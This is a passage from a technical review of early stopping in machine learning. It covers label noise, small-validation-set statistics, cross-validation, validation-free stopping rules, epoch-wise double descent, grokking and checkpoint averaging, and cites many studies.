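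Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared training with and without early stopping. They assumed that the inputs were normally distributed and that the labels were drawn at random from a true logistic model, so no classifier could predict every label. Without early stopping, the model's expected loss on new examples grows to infinity as training continues, and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount. With a well-chosen stopping time, the expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows, even when there are more input variables than examples.

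Accuracy also suffers, although it does not depend on the size of the weights. For one class of problems, in which few directions matter and the inputs outnumber the n training examples, any classifier that gets all the training labels right has an error rate above the best possible by at least a constant multiple of 1/√(ln n). Halving that lower bound requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Early stopping needs far fewer examples, because the number grows only as a power of the accuracy wanted. However, the stopping time in these proofs depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice. The results show what a perfectly chosen stopping time could achieve, and one chosen with a small validation set may do much worse.

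The link to weight decay still holds for other losses, but more loosely. For any smooth convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), the same paper sets λ = 1/(ηt) and compares the early-stopped weights with those that minimise the loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. The early-stopped weight vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, used the same match to bound the error of early stopping in a family of models that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression. Apart from logarithmic factors, the excess error falls as √(d/n), where d is the number of inputs. They obtained the same rate for ridge.

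### Do networks fit clean labels first?

The loss of a network with hidden units is not convex, and the directions in weight space that most affect it can change during training. Experiments can help show whether such networks also learn signal before noise. Adding wrong labels on purpose is a convenient way to test this, because the researcher knows which labels are noise.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fit the random labels. The researchers also counted how many validation images the networks classified differently after a tiny change to the image. This number rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real labels to fitting random ones, so fitting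 the noise required a much more complex boundary between classes.

A theorem in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) explains how this can happen. Suppose the inputs form tight clusters, all members of a cluster have the same true label, and a minority are mislabelled. If 17 of 20 near-identical images are labelled +1 and 3 are labelled −1, a weight change that moves all 20 predictions together is pushed towards +1 by 17 examples and towards −1 by 3. The shared prediction quickly moves towards the average label, 0.7, which has the correct sign. To fit the three wrong labels, the network has to give very different outputs for almost identical images, which takes a large change in the weights and many more steps. In the linear calculation, the correct labels lie mostly in directions of high curvature and the errors in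 directions of low curvature.

Under narrow conditions, an early-stopped network gives the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The network must have one hidden layer, gradient descent must train only the weights into that layer, and the loss must be squared error. Label values lie between −1 and 1, and the share of wrong labels in any cluster of training examples can't exceed one eighth of the gap between neighbouring values. That allows up to 25% wrong labels with two classes, but less than 3% with ten evenly spaced ones.

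The experiments in the same paper went well beyond those limits. With early stopping, a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights recovered nearly all the true labels of 50,000 MNIST training images after the researchers had randomised half of them. After 200 epochs it had fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and its test accuracy had dropped. In a smaller test, a network with 1,000 hidden units trained on 400 artificial examples in two clusters, with about 15% of the labels wrong. It classified well after a few iterations and overfitted later. That matches the theory at a realistic size for a small dataset, but Li and colleagues generated the data to fit their assumptions.

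Real images seem to satisfy at least the premise about order. Using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, Li and colleagues measured how strongly a network's predictions respond to changes in its weights along different directions. The network had about 270,000 weights, but only 10 to 20 directions produced a response more than a tenth as strong as the strongest.

These results don't establish how long the gap between learning and overfitting lasts. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used an approximation from statistical physics to study networks with one hidden layer, on data where the answer depends on a single unknown combination of the inputs. The network finds that combination early. Serious overfitting begins only after a time proportional to the number of hidden units, and the network then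 loses the combination. A wider network therefore allows more time in which to stop, provided that the number of examples grows with the number of weights, so someone with a fixed, small dataset can't count on this extra time.

### Why a large network need not overfit more

If a network learns simple patterns first, its size should matter less than its number of weights suggests. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, tested this on seven problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a vehicle from camera images. They used between 100 and 1,000 training examples per problem and networks with 2 to 800 hidden units. The largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. Using a network that was slightly too small usually reduced accuracy more than using one that was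 far too large.

To find out why stopping early restrains a network, Caruana and colleagues saved the best version of networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units on the pronunciation task. They then trained a network with 800 hidden units and compared its predictions with those of each saved network as training went on. They were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on. Stopping the large network early therefore gives a model much like the best version of a smaller network. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the small initial weights, since a network can represent complicated functions only after many updates have made its weights large.

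They give a second reason. A function can be nearly flat in one region and change quickly in another, and limiting the size of the whole model forces a compromise between the two. The researchers fitted polynomials and networks to 20 noisy points from such a function. Every polynomial they tried either missed the quick changes or overfitted the nearly flat region, while networks with up to 100 hidden units followed both regions.

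Some small networks also overfitted considerably on the pronunciation task when training ran too long, so choosing a small network is no substitute for early stopping. But the researchers chose each network's best epoch on a large test set, which someone with a few hundred examples doesn't have.

The training algorithm also mattered. On the 20-point problem, conjugate gradient, a faster method that uses curvature, reached a lower training error than ordinary gradient descent but overfitted much more. Linear regression suggests a reason. Newton's method divides each step by the curvature, so after t steps it has covered the same fraction of the distance to the solution, 1 − (1 − η)^t, in every direction. Stopping it early would therefore hold back signal and noise in equal proportion. Conjugate gradient doesn't equalize the directions completely, but any method that speeds up the slow ones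 weakens the case for stopping early.

### When the noise comes first, or does no harm

Early stopping works well against random labelling mistakes because they have little in common with one another, but it can fail when mistakes are systematic. If an annotator labels every husky photographed in snow as a wolf, the mistakes share a pattern across many images, and that pattern lies in a strong direction. Gradient descent still learns strong directions before weak ones, but the directions learned first can no longer be assumed to hold mostly signal. In the least-squares example, a mistake along the direction with s = 1 would be 99.5% fitted after 50 steps. A true pattern of the same strength would be fitted equally fast, so no stopping time could keep the pattern and leave out the mistake. Validation loss would not reveal the problem if the same annotator had labelled the validation set. The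 theorem of Li and colleagues does not cover this case because it limits the share of wrong labels in every cluster.

The argument also takes for granted that fitting noise late in training does harm, and recent experiments cast doubt on this for large networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, to which they added 1,400 pictures of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Shallow and small networks behaved as the argument predicts, and their error on new cats and dogs rose as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks did best after they had memorised every car, and early stopping gave them almost no benefit. (This differs from epoch-wise double descent, a later section's subject, in which test error rises during training and then falls again.)

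Their mathematical model shows how this is possible. It replaces the network with a kernel method, which predicts from fixed measures of similarity between examples. One part of the kernel, of strength μ₁, learns the rule that the examples share. Another part, of strength μ⋆, can fit each training example separately with little effect on predictions elsewhere. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps only when

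μ₁/μ⋆ > [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

The threshold is 0.83 with 20% random labels and 0.44 with 50%, so early stopping helps with more kernels when labels are noisier. When the ratio is below the threshold, training to the end gives the lowest error because the part that fits examples separately absorbs enough of the noise. The number of examples per input affects how much early stopping helps, but not the threshold. For the kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová examined most closely, the gains were typically a few tenths of a percentage point. They have not established whether deep networks come to resemble such a kernel during training, or which network features would cause this.

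## Early stopping when there is little validation data

Early stopping tends to help most when training data are scarce, which is also when the right epoch to stop at is hardest to find. Holding out more examples for validation usually makes the network worse, because it can't learn from them. Holding out too few makes the validation scores so noisy that training may stop at the wrong time.

### How noisy a small validation set is

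Suppose a network classifies 80% of new examples correctly and the validation set has 50 examples. The standard error of the measured accuracy, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. The same network could easily score 74% on one such validation set and 86% on another. With 200 examples the standard error is 2.8 points, and reducing it to one point takes 1,600.

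Choosing an epoch depends on the differences between checkpoints' scores, which are less noisy than the scores themselves. All the checkpoints are scored on the same examples, so an unusually hard validation set lowers all their scores together. Suppose that, across all new examples, only the later of two checkpoints is right on 5% and only the earlier is right on 3%. The later checkpoint is then 2 points more accurate. On 50 shared examples, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points, compared with 7.8 if each checkpoint had its own 50 examples. The 4.0-point error is still twice the true difference, and the better checkpoint would tie or score lower about 40% of the time.

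### Why the best score is too optimistic

The best of many validation scores is partly due to luck, and the effect can be large when there are few examples. If 20 unrelated networks all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score among them on 50 examples would average about 90%. Successive checkpoints of one network resemble each other, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. Their best score therefore overstates accuracy by less, but it is still too high on average.

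In this example, the choice does no harm because all the networks are equally good, but it would be a mistake to report 90% as the chosen network's accuracy. An unbiased estimate has to come from a test set that was not used to make the choice.

A separate test set uses up still more data. Nested cross-validation avoids a permanent split by testing on each part of the data in turn. The user divides the data into, say, five outer folds, sets one aside, and splits the other four further to choose the stopping point and any other settings. The user then trains a network on those four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this for each outer fold. With three inner folds, this takes 15 training runs for every combination of settings, plus five final runs. The result measures the training procedure rather than any single network.

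How much the choice can inflate a score depends on how many epochs the user compares. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets this as an exercise with three cases, which Hoeffding's inequality solves. For one network chosen in advance and v validation examples, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the validation error rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2vε²). Setting this probability to δ gives the largest excess to expect with confidence 1 − δ:

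- If training always ends at the same epoch and keeps the last weights, the excess is at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2v).
- If the user keeps the best of T epochs, each epoch gets a share δ/T of the allowed failure probability, and the limit becomes √(ln(T/δ) / 2v).
- With patience, nobody knows in advance how many epochs there will be. Epoch t can get a share δ/(t(t + 1)), because these shares add up to δ however long training lasts. If the best epoch is t*, the limit is √(ln(t*(t* + 1)/δ) / 2v).

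The table gives these limits in percentage points, with 95% confidence.

| Validation examples | Epoch fixed in advance | Best of 100 epochs | Patience, best epoch is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.3 | 27.6 | 31.4 |
| 200 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

The number of epochs matters much less than the number of validation examples because it affects the limit only through a logarithm. Stopping with patience gives a lower limit if the best epoch comes early. With 50 examples and a best epoch of 5, the limit is 25.3 points, lower than for the best of 100. These limits hold for any set of candidates, including unrelated ones, so they overstate the problem for checkpoints that make nearly the same predictions. Even so, a validation score from 50 examples guarantees very little about true accuracy.

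### How much data to withhold

Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, calculated the best share of the data to use for validation when examples greatly outnumber weights. For a network with m weights, where m is large, the share is

1 / √(2m)

which is about 7% for 100 weights and 1% for 5,000. The share is so small because early stopping has almost nothing to offer in this setting. With n examples, training to the end gives weights that miss the true ones by a random amount, which adds m/(2n) to the loss on average. Gradient descent approaches these final weights along a nearly straight line. Half the time it comes from the side away from the true weights, so it never passes a better point. The other half of the time it does pass one, but when there are many weights, the path is almost at right angles to the line joining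 the final weights to the true ones. The best point on the path is therefore barely closer to the truth than the end.

For a network with m weights trained on n examples, stopping at the perfect moment lowers the added loss on average only from m/(2n) to (m − ½)/(2n), a reduction of 0.5% for 100 weights. Withholding data for validation raises the added loss by far more. By the same theory, a network with 100 weights has about 14% more added loss with the best split between training and validation data than it would after training to the end on all the examples. Withholding 20% of the data raises the figure to 27%.

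Amari and colleagues checked the theory by simulating a network with eight inputs, eight hidden units and 108 weights. In their results, which also appear in the conference paper *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, training to the end on all the data worked best when there were more than about 30 examples per weight. With fewer examples, early stopping reduced the error considerably. The size of the validation set then made little difference until examples became very scarce, when small validation sets gave more variable results.

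For 108 weights, the dividing line is 3,240 examples. For the network with 5,050 weights at the start of this report, it is about 150,000, so almost all small datasets fall well below it. Amari and colleagues explain informally why early stopping helps below this line. With fewer examples, the final weights can be much further from the true weights, relative to how far away the starting weights were, so nearly every training path passes a better point before it ends. In the extreme case, the starting weights are closer to the true weights than training is likely to get, and it is best not to train at all.

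The formula for the best split is less useful below the line. It assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly, that training minimises the negative log-likelihood (which includes cross-entropy), that no weights are redundant, and that there are many more examples than weights. Amari and colleagues still offer it as a rough guide for datasets somewhat below the line, but for a modern network with a million weights and only 1,000 examples, it would give a validation set of less than one example. When there are about as many examples as weights, or fewer, they recommend regularisation or k-fold cross-validation because a single split takes too much information from the training set.

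### Using every example for training

Cross-validation can choose the number of epochs without permanently giving up any data. With 200 examples and five folds, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network on four folds (160 examples) for a generous number of epochs, and record its loss on the remaining 40 after each epoch.
2. Repeat this with each of the other folds as the validation set.
3. Average the five loss curves and find the epoch with the lowest average.
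4. Train a new network on all 200 examples for that number of epochs.

With five-fold cross-validation, every example contributes to the choice of when to stop training. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error falls from 6.3 percentage points with 40 validation examples to roughly 2.8 with 200. The second figure is less certain because the five networks share much of their training data, so their errors are not independent.

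The procedure takes six training runs instead of one, which adds little computing time for a small network. A more serious drawback is that no validation data are left to show when the final network begins to overfit. It may do so earlier or later than the other five because its random starting weights are different. If the five curves reach their minima at epochs 12, 15, 30, 41 and 60, the average curve does not show this spread, and the number of epochs chosen from it is unlikely to suit the sixth network.

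The larger training set also makes each epoch longer. With batches of 20, an epoch takes eight steps on 160 examples and ten on 200, so 30 epochs take 240 steps on the smaller set and 300 on the larger. Keeping the number of epochs fixed, rather than the number of steps, therefore allows somewhat longer training. That is the right direction if more data makes the best stopping time later, as it does in the linear calculation above, but how much longer to train is a guess. Seldin also warns that cross-validation is a heuristic, and that comparing too many models with it can overfit the validation folds, just as with a single validation set.

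Another option is to keep all five networks, each with the weights that did best on its own validation fold, and average their predictions. This removes the sixth run and the need to guess how long it should last. Each example helps to train four of the five networks, and a badly chosen epoch in one network does less damage when the other four stopped at good epochs. However, every prediction requires running all five networks instead of one. The validation scores also remain optimistic, because each fold was used to choose its network's epoch, so measuring the accuracy of the average still requires data from outside the five folds.

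The benefit of combining networks depends on whether they make different mistakes. Seldin illustrates this for majority voting, which is similar to averaging. If five classifiers are each wrong on a different fifth of the inputs, at most one is wrong on any input, so the vote is always right. If all five make the same predictions, the vote is no better than any one of them. Networks from five-fold cross-validation fall in between, because any two share three quarters of their training examples.

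### Stopping without a validation set

*Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues, 2017) proposes a rule that uses only the gradients from training. The training gradient is an average over the training examples, so it depends partly on which examples happen to be in the set. At the weights that are best for new examples, the gradient averaged over all possible examples is zero, but the training gradient usually is not. The rule is therefore to stop training once the training gradient is no larger than chance alone would make it.

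With n training examples and m weights, the test works like this:

1. For each weight k, compute the average gradient g_k over the training examples.
2. Compute the variance s_k² of the gradient for that weight from one example to another. If the true gradient were zero, g_k² would average about s_k²/n.
3. Divide the observed g_k² by that amount, which gives n g_k²/s_k².
4. Average this ratio over all m weights.
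5. Stop when the average falls below 1.

In symbols, training stops when

1 − (n/m) Σ g_k²/s_k² > 0

Suppose there are 200 examples and the gradient for one weight has a variance of 0.04. An average gradient of 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.02² / (0.04/200) = 2, which suggests that, taken together, the examples still indicate which way the weight should move. When the average gradient has shrunk to 0.01, the ratio is 0.5, and the gradient could easily be due to chance.

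When training uses small batches, the batch size replaces n and the gradients come from the current batch. The ratio then varies a lot from step to step, so Mahsereci and colleagues smooth it with a running average. They also compute it separately for groups of weights that learn at different speeds, such as the layers of a network, and average the results. Estimating the variances increases the computation needed for the gradients by about 25%.

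The most relevant experiment on the gradient test trained a logistic regression with 496 features on 200 examples from a breast-cancer dataset and kept 369 other examples for testing. One run withheld 60 of the 200 for validation. Its validation loss fell throughout training, so there was no signal to stop, although the test loss had begun to rise. The other run trained on all 200 examples and used the gradient test instead of validation data to decide when to stop. It stopped slightly too early, but its test loss at that point was lower than the first run's at any epoch, so the 60 extra training examples helped more than perfect timing would have.

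The stopping test was less reliable when validation data were plentiful. On MNIST, with 40,000 training images and 10,000 for validation, it did at least as well as validation-based stopping in three runs with small batches. But when every step used the whole training set, it stopped too soon, with a test loss of 0.12 compared with 0.09 for validation-based stopping.

The rule measures how large the gradient is relative to chance, which doesn't show whether the network has already passed a better point. It is based on the assumption that such a point exists on the way to the training minimum. Mahsereci and colleagues built artificial problems in which the path never passed such a point, and the rule stopped training while more of it would still have helped. Apicella and colleagues also caution that stopping rules based only on training data can bias the choice of model and inflate estimates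 of its performance. A test set is still needed to measure performance.

*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) chooses an epoch without a validation set, by measuring how well the gradients of individual examples line up with the network's weights. The paper compared the test accuracy of this method with that of choosing the epoch using validation sets containing 10% and 1% of the data. It also tested two other rules that need no validation set: LabelWave, which tracks changes in the network's predictions, and Gradient Disparity, which uses the average distance between gradients. The new measure matched or beat most of the alternatives across datasets and networks. With a vision transformer, a type of image network, it did better than the 1% validation set, but that is a weak baseline when data are scarce, since 1% of 1,000 images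 is only ten.

Hines and Hines (2026), in *ScoreStop*, turned a related idea into a formal statistical test, but for boosted decision trees, which add one small tree at a time, rather than neural networks. Their rule keeps the validation set and changes how training uses it. For each validation example, they multiply the next tree's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to the current prediction. The average of these products shows how fast the loss would change if the model moved in the direction of that tree. With v validation examples, the test statistic is

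T = v × (average product)² / (average squared product)

If the current model is already the best possible, T exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time when v is large. Boosting stops when T is too small to show that the next tree matters. Unlike a patience setting, this threshold has the same meaning on any dataset. Hines and Hines describe the rule as competitive with stopping on the validation loss. But the 5% figure depends on a large validation set, so the test doesn't solve the problem of having only 50 examples.

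### Training for a fixed number of epochs

The simplest way to avoid a noisy stopping decision is to train for a fixed number of epochs. *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) compared early stopping with a fixed 300 epochs on METABRIC, a dataset of 1,936 breast-cancer patients with nine predictors each. The task was to predict the risk of dying from breast cancer over time, allowing for deaths from other causes and for patients whose follow-up ended before they died.

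They tested two neural networks, DeSurv and DeepHit, with five outer and three inner folds. They used the inner folds to choose settings such as the learning rate, number of hidden units and strength of dropout and weight decay. In one version, every network trained for 300 epochs, while in the other, training in the inner folds could stop early, with a patience of 20 epochs. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between predicted risks and actual outcomes, and the integrated version averages it over time. The other scores measure how well the predictions rank patients by risk.

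| Score, averaged over five outer folds | DeSurv, 300 epochs | DeSurv, early stopping | DeepHit, 300 epochs | DeepHit, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Brier score (lower is better) | 0.152 | 0.184 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Brier score at 5 years (lower is better) | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Area under the curve at 5 years (higher is better) | 0.738 | 0.699 | 0.728 | 0.718 |
| Uno's concordance (higher is better) | 0.641 | 0.609 | 0.624 | 0.607 |
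| Antolini's concordance (higher is better) | 0.679 | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.669 |

The fixed budget did better than early stopping in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was DeepHit on Antolini's concordance, where early stopping scored 0.043 higher. Sierra and colleagues point out that DeepHit's training loss includes a term for ranking patients correctly, so stopping on that loss favours this score.

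DeSurv's integrated Brier score was much worse with early stopping, mostly because the results were unstable across folds. The median over the five folds was 0.156 with early stopping and 0.152 without, a difference of only 0.004, but the means differed by 0.032. For the mean with early stopping to be so far above the median, at least one fold must have scored 0.22 or worse.

Validation noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because each inner validation set had about 500 patients. Sierra and colleagues suspect a conflict between two criteria. They stopped training based on each network's own loss but chose the settings by the integrated Brier score, so the inner folds compared networks on a measure that hadn't determined when they stopped. The same patients also influenced both decisions, which makes the choice of settings more vulnerable to chance.

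Other features of the experiment may have favoured the fixed budget. Some of DeSurv's learning rates were as low as 0.00005, and a patience of 20 may have ended those runs while the network was still improving slowly. Many of the candidate settings included dropout or weight decay, so the networks that trained for 300 epochs had other protection against overfitting. The figure of 300 came from the paper that introduced DeSurv, and that paper had already used METABRIC. A user with an unfamiliar dataset would have to find a suitable number of epochs, for example by cross-validation.

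## When longer training would have done better

In some experiments, validation error rises and then, thousands of epochs later, falls below its earlier minimum. Stopping training after a set patience means assuming this won't happen once the error has risen for long enough. The usual argument for stopping early is that networks learn signal before noise, but some of the signal may be slow to learn too.

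### A second fall in test error

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs. Before training, they gave a fixed share of the images, often 10% or 20%, a randomly chosen wrong label. With 20% wrong labels, the outcome depended on the size of the network. Small networks never came close to fitting the training set, and their test error kept falling. Medium-sized networks could only just fit it, and their test error fell once and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large networks, test error fell, rose until the network had nearly fitted every training label, and then fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues named this pattern epoch-wise double descent. (The double descent described at the start of this report appears as a network grows larger, not as training grows longer.)

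Their informal explanation is that a network barely able to fit the labels has effectively one way to do so, and fitting the wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. When a network has more capacity than it needs, many sets of weights fit the labels, and gradient descent tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with less distortion elsewhere. They suggest that training longer acts like using a larger network, because it increases the number of examples the network can fit.

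The second fall matters only if it goes below the first minimum. Stephenson and Lee (2021) studied when it does in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 10% wrong labels, using ten random starts per setting. Below 2.5%, they saw no double descent. Between 2.5% and 5%, test error was lowest at the end of training, and in a wider network this was true up to 7.5%. At 10% there was a clear second fall, but the first minimum was lower, so early stopping gave the better network.

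These limits do not always apply. Nakkiran and colleagues reported a case with 10% wrong labels in which the error at the end of training was lower than at its first minimum. But they found no epoch-wise double descent in any setting without added label noise, including CIFAR-100, whose original labels are less reliable than those of CIFAR-10.

Longer training may also fail to bring a second fall in test loss. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. In the largest network, which had six hidden layers, test loss rose from about epoch 100 to epoch 7,000 and then fell. In the two smaller networks, it did not fall a second time within a million epochs, although by the end they fit the wrong labels about as well as the largest did.

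All of these experiments used CIFAR-10's full 50,000 training images or a similarly large set. An ordinary network would count as large for a few hundred examples, because they are much easier to fit, but these results don't show how often a second fall occurs on datasets of that size.

### Several U-shaped curves added together

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, give a different explanation. They argue that parts of a model learn at different speeds and that each has its own best stopping time. The total error is then a sum of U-shaped curves, and this sum can have more than one minimum.

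The proof is for linear regression with many more examples than inputs. As earlier in this report, each input contributes sβ²(1 − g)² + (σ²/n)g² to the error, where g is the fraction of the full fit that training has covered. This contribution falls while the model learns signal and rises once the model is mostly fitting noise.

The two inputs in the table come from an illustration by Heckel and Yilmaz. The fast input has s = 1 and a true weight β of 1.5, the slow one has s = 0.0225 and a true weight of 10, and the learning rate is 0.05. Both inputs have the same amount of signal (sβ² = 2.25), but the slow one takes about 44 times as long to learn. The noise level, σ²/n = 1.5, is invented.

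| Step | Error from fast input | Error from slow input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 2.15 | 3.06 |
| 70 | 1.42 | 1.93 | 3.35 |
| 814 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Full fit | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The total reaches its first minimum at step 20 and does not fall below that value until step 178. Even with a perfectly accurate validation curve, a patience of 150 steps would halt training at step 170 and restore the weights from step 20. Training to step 814 would have reduced the error by another fifth.

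Heckel and Yilmaz propose making the parts learn at similar speeds. If the slow input has a learning rate 44 times as high, both inputs reach their minimum of 0.90 at step 18, and the total is 1.80. No stopping time gives a total that low when the two share a learning rate. Speeding up the slow input helps here because that input holds as much signal as the fast one. The ideal learning rates depend on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so Heckel and Yilmaz suggest trying several values.

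They applied the idea to two image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the last layer learned much faster than the others. Giving it a smaller learning rate removed the double descent and lowered the minimum test error. Giving the later half of ResNet18's layers a smaller learning rate also removed the double descent. Their theory gives an error bound for networks with one hidden layer but doesn't cover either of these networks. The bound also requires a number of hidden units that grows as the tenth power of the number of examples.

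Stephenson and Lee also attribute the second fall to informative patterns that are slow to learn, and they tested this by removing fine detail from the training images. Keeping only the 100 strongest directions of variation eliminated the double descent but made the network less accurate, as expected if the detail was useful. They then left the images unchanged and replaced the last layer's weights at each checkpoint with an estimate of their values after unlimited training. This removed the double descent at every noise level they tried, up to 40%. When some labels were wrong, it also gave a lower test error than standard training.

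### Grokking

The longest delays come from small sets of arithmetic examples. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to fill in missing entries in tables such as division modulo 97. Modulo 97, whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn the structure from the examples. They used half of the division table's 9,312 entries for training and the rest for validation.

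Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, while validation accuracy was still at chance, about 1%. Validation accuracy showed little sign of improving until step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

Early stopping with an ordinary patience setting would have halted training long before the jump. With the paper's usual batches of 512 examples, an epoch takes about nine steps. Validation loss began to rise at about step 100, or epoch 11, and did not start falling again until about step 100,000, or epoch 11,000. A patience of 20 epochs, or even 1,000, would have restored a network that was almost useless on new examples. Monitoring validation accuracy would not have helped, because it barely moved in that period. Choosing the best checkpoint after training would have found the better network only if someone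 had planned a run of several hundred thousand steps.

The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. When Power and colleagues trained on about 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more nearly together.

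Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise within 100,000 steps, compared with most of the alternatives, which included dropout at a drop rate of 0.1. But long training did not always lead to generalisation. On one more complicated formula, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that grokking can occur in linear regression with weight decay, so it requires neither a transformer nor hidden units. The paper also proved that changing the training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. The linear calculation earlier in this report suggests how the delay arises. When inputs outnumber examples, the training loss does not depend on the weights in some directions, so only weight decay can change them. If weight decay multiplies them by 0.9999 at every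 step, shrinking them by 99% takes about 46,000 steps, compared with 44 steps to fit a direction with s = 1. Large starting weights in those directions could therefore spoil predictions on new examples long after the model had fitted the training set.

Weight decay can't be the full explanation, because the division run didn't use it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay. Even after that model has almost learned the useful pattern, its fit to irrelevant inputs can keep test accuracy low.

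### Does grokking happen on real data?

An arithmetic table is an unusual dataset because one exact rule accounts for every entry and no label is wrong. So a network that finds the rule can reach 100% accuracy on new examples, which no amount of training can achieve on noisy data.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, text and molecules. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, re-examined the image example, which used MNIST's handwritten digits. Grokking there required multiplying the starting weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Chou and colleagues compare the final accuracy of about 80% with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, although that figure is typical of training on the full dataset. When they removed both unusual conditions, the grokking disappeared.

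Because they changed the starting weights and the amount of data together, the test doesn't show whether 1,000 images with ordinary starting weights would cause a delay. It does show that the late improvement in this example was partly a recovery from a bad start. Chou and colleagues trained a fresh linear classifier on the outputs of the last hidden layer, a method called a linear probe. The probe's accuracy fell before the network's test accuracy rose, so the hidden layers were getting worse at separating the classes during that time. On arithmetic and similar artificial tasks, the hidden layers were already getting better at this before test accuracy rose.

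Other reports of grokking on standard datasets may not concern ordinary accuracy. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes one prominent example as a delayed gain in robustness to adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause mistakes. The evidence gives little reason to train on a small, noisy dataset for 100,000 steps in the hope of a jump in accuracy. If validation accuracy is stuck at chance while training accuracy is perfect, smaller starting weights and stronger weight decay are worth trying first.

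### Checkpoints that are better once averaged

A later checkpoint can be worth keeping even when its own validation score is worse. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (by Ranjan, Garg and colleagues) is named for cases where one checkpoint beats another on its own but loses after weights or predictions are averaged. Weight averaging makes a single network from the mean of the weights from every epoch so far. Ensembling averages the predictions of networks from separate runs.

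The table shows test error for weight averaging followed by temperature scaling. The middle column of results uses the ordinary network's validation score to choose the last epoch to include in the average, and the final column uses the averaged network's score. Some errors are so high because human annotators made similar mistakes in the CIFAR-10 training and test labels.

| Dataset | Best single checkpoint | Averaged, chosen by ordinary score | Averaged, chosen by averaged score |
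|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong | 28.63% | 27.13% | 24.84% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% |
| Satellite images, 62 land uses | 43.20% | 42.69% | 39.92% |

On the satellite images, averaging reduced the error by only half a percentage point when the epoch was chosen using the ordinary score, but by more than three points when it was chosen using the averaged score. With clean labels, the choice of score made no difference.

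Ranjan and colleagues offer an explanation based on how predictions change during training. On the CIFAR-10 label set with the most mistakes, a network's predictions switched class from one epoch to the next about twice as often for mislabelled training images as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of this unstable memorisation while keeping what the network continues to learn from the correct labels. It also flattened the double descent peak in most cases. The benefit extended to census data, where ordinary networks predicting income began to overfit badly at about epoch 5, while an ensemble of weight-averaged networks kept improving until about epoch 20.

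Early stopping can use the averaged network directly. After epoch t, the program updates the running average with

w̄ ← w̄ + (w − w̄)/t

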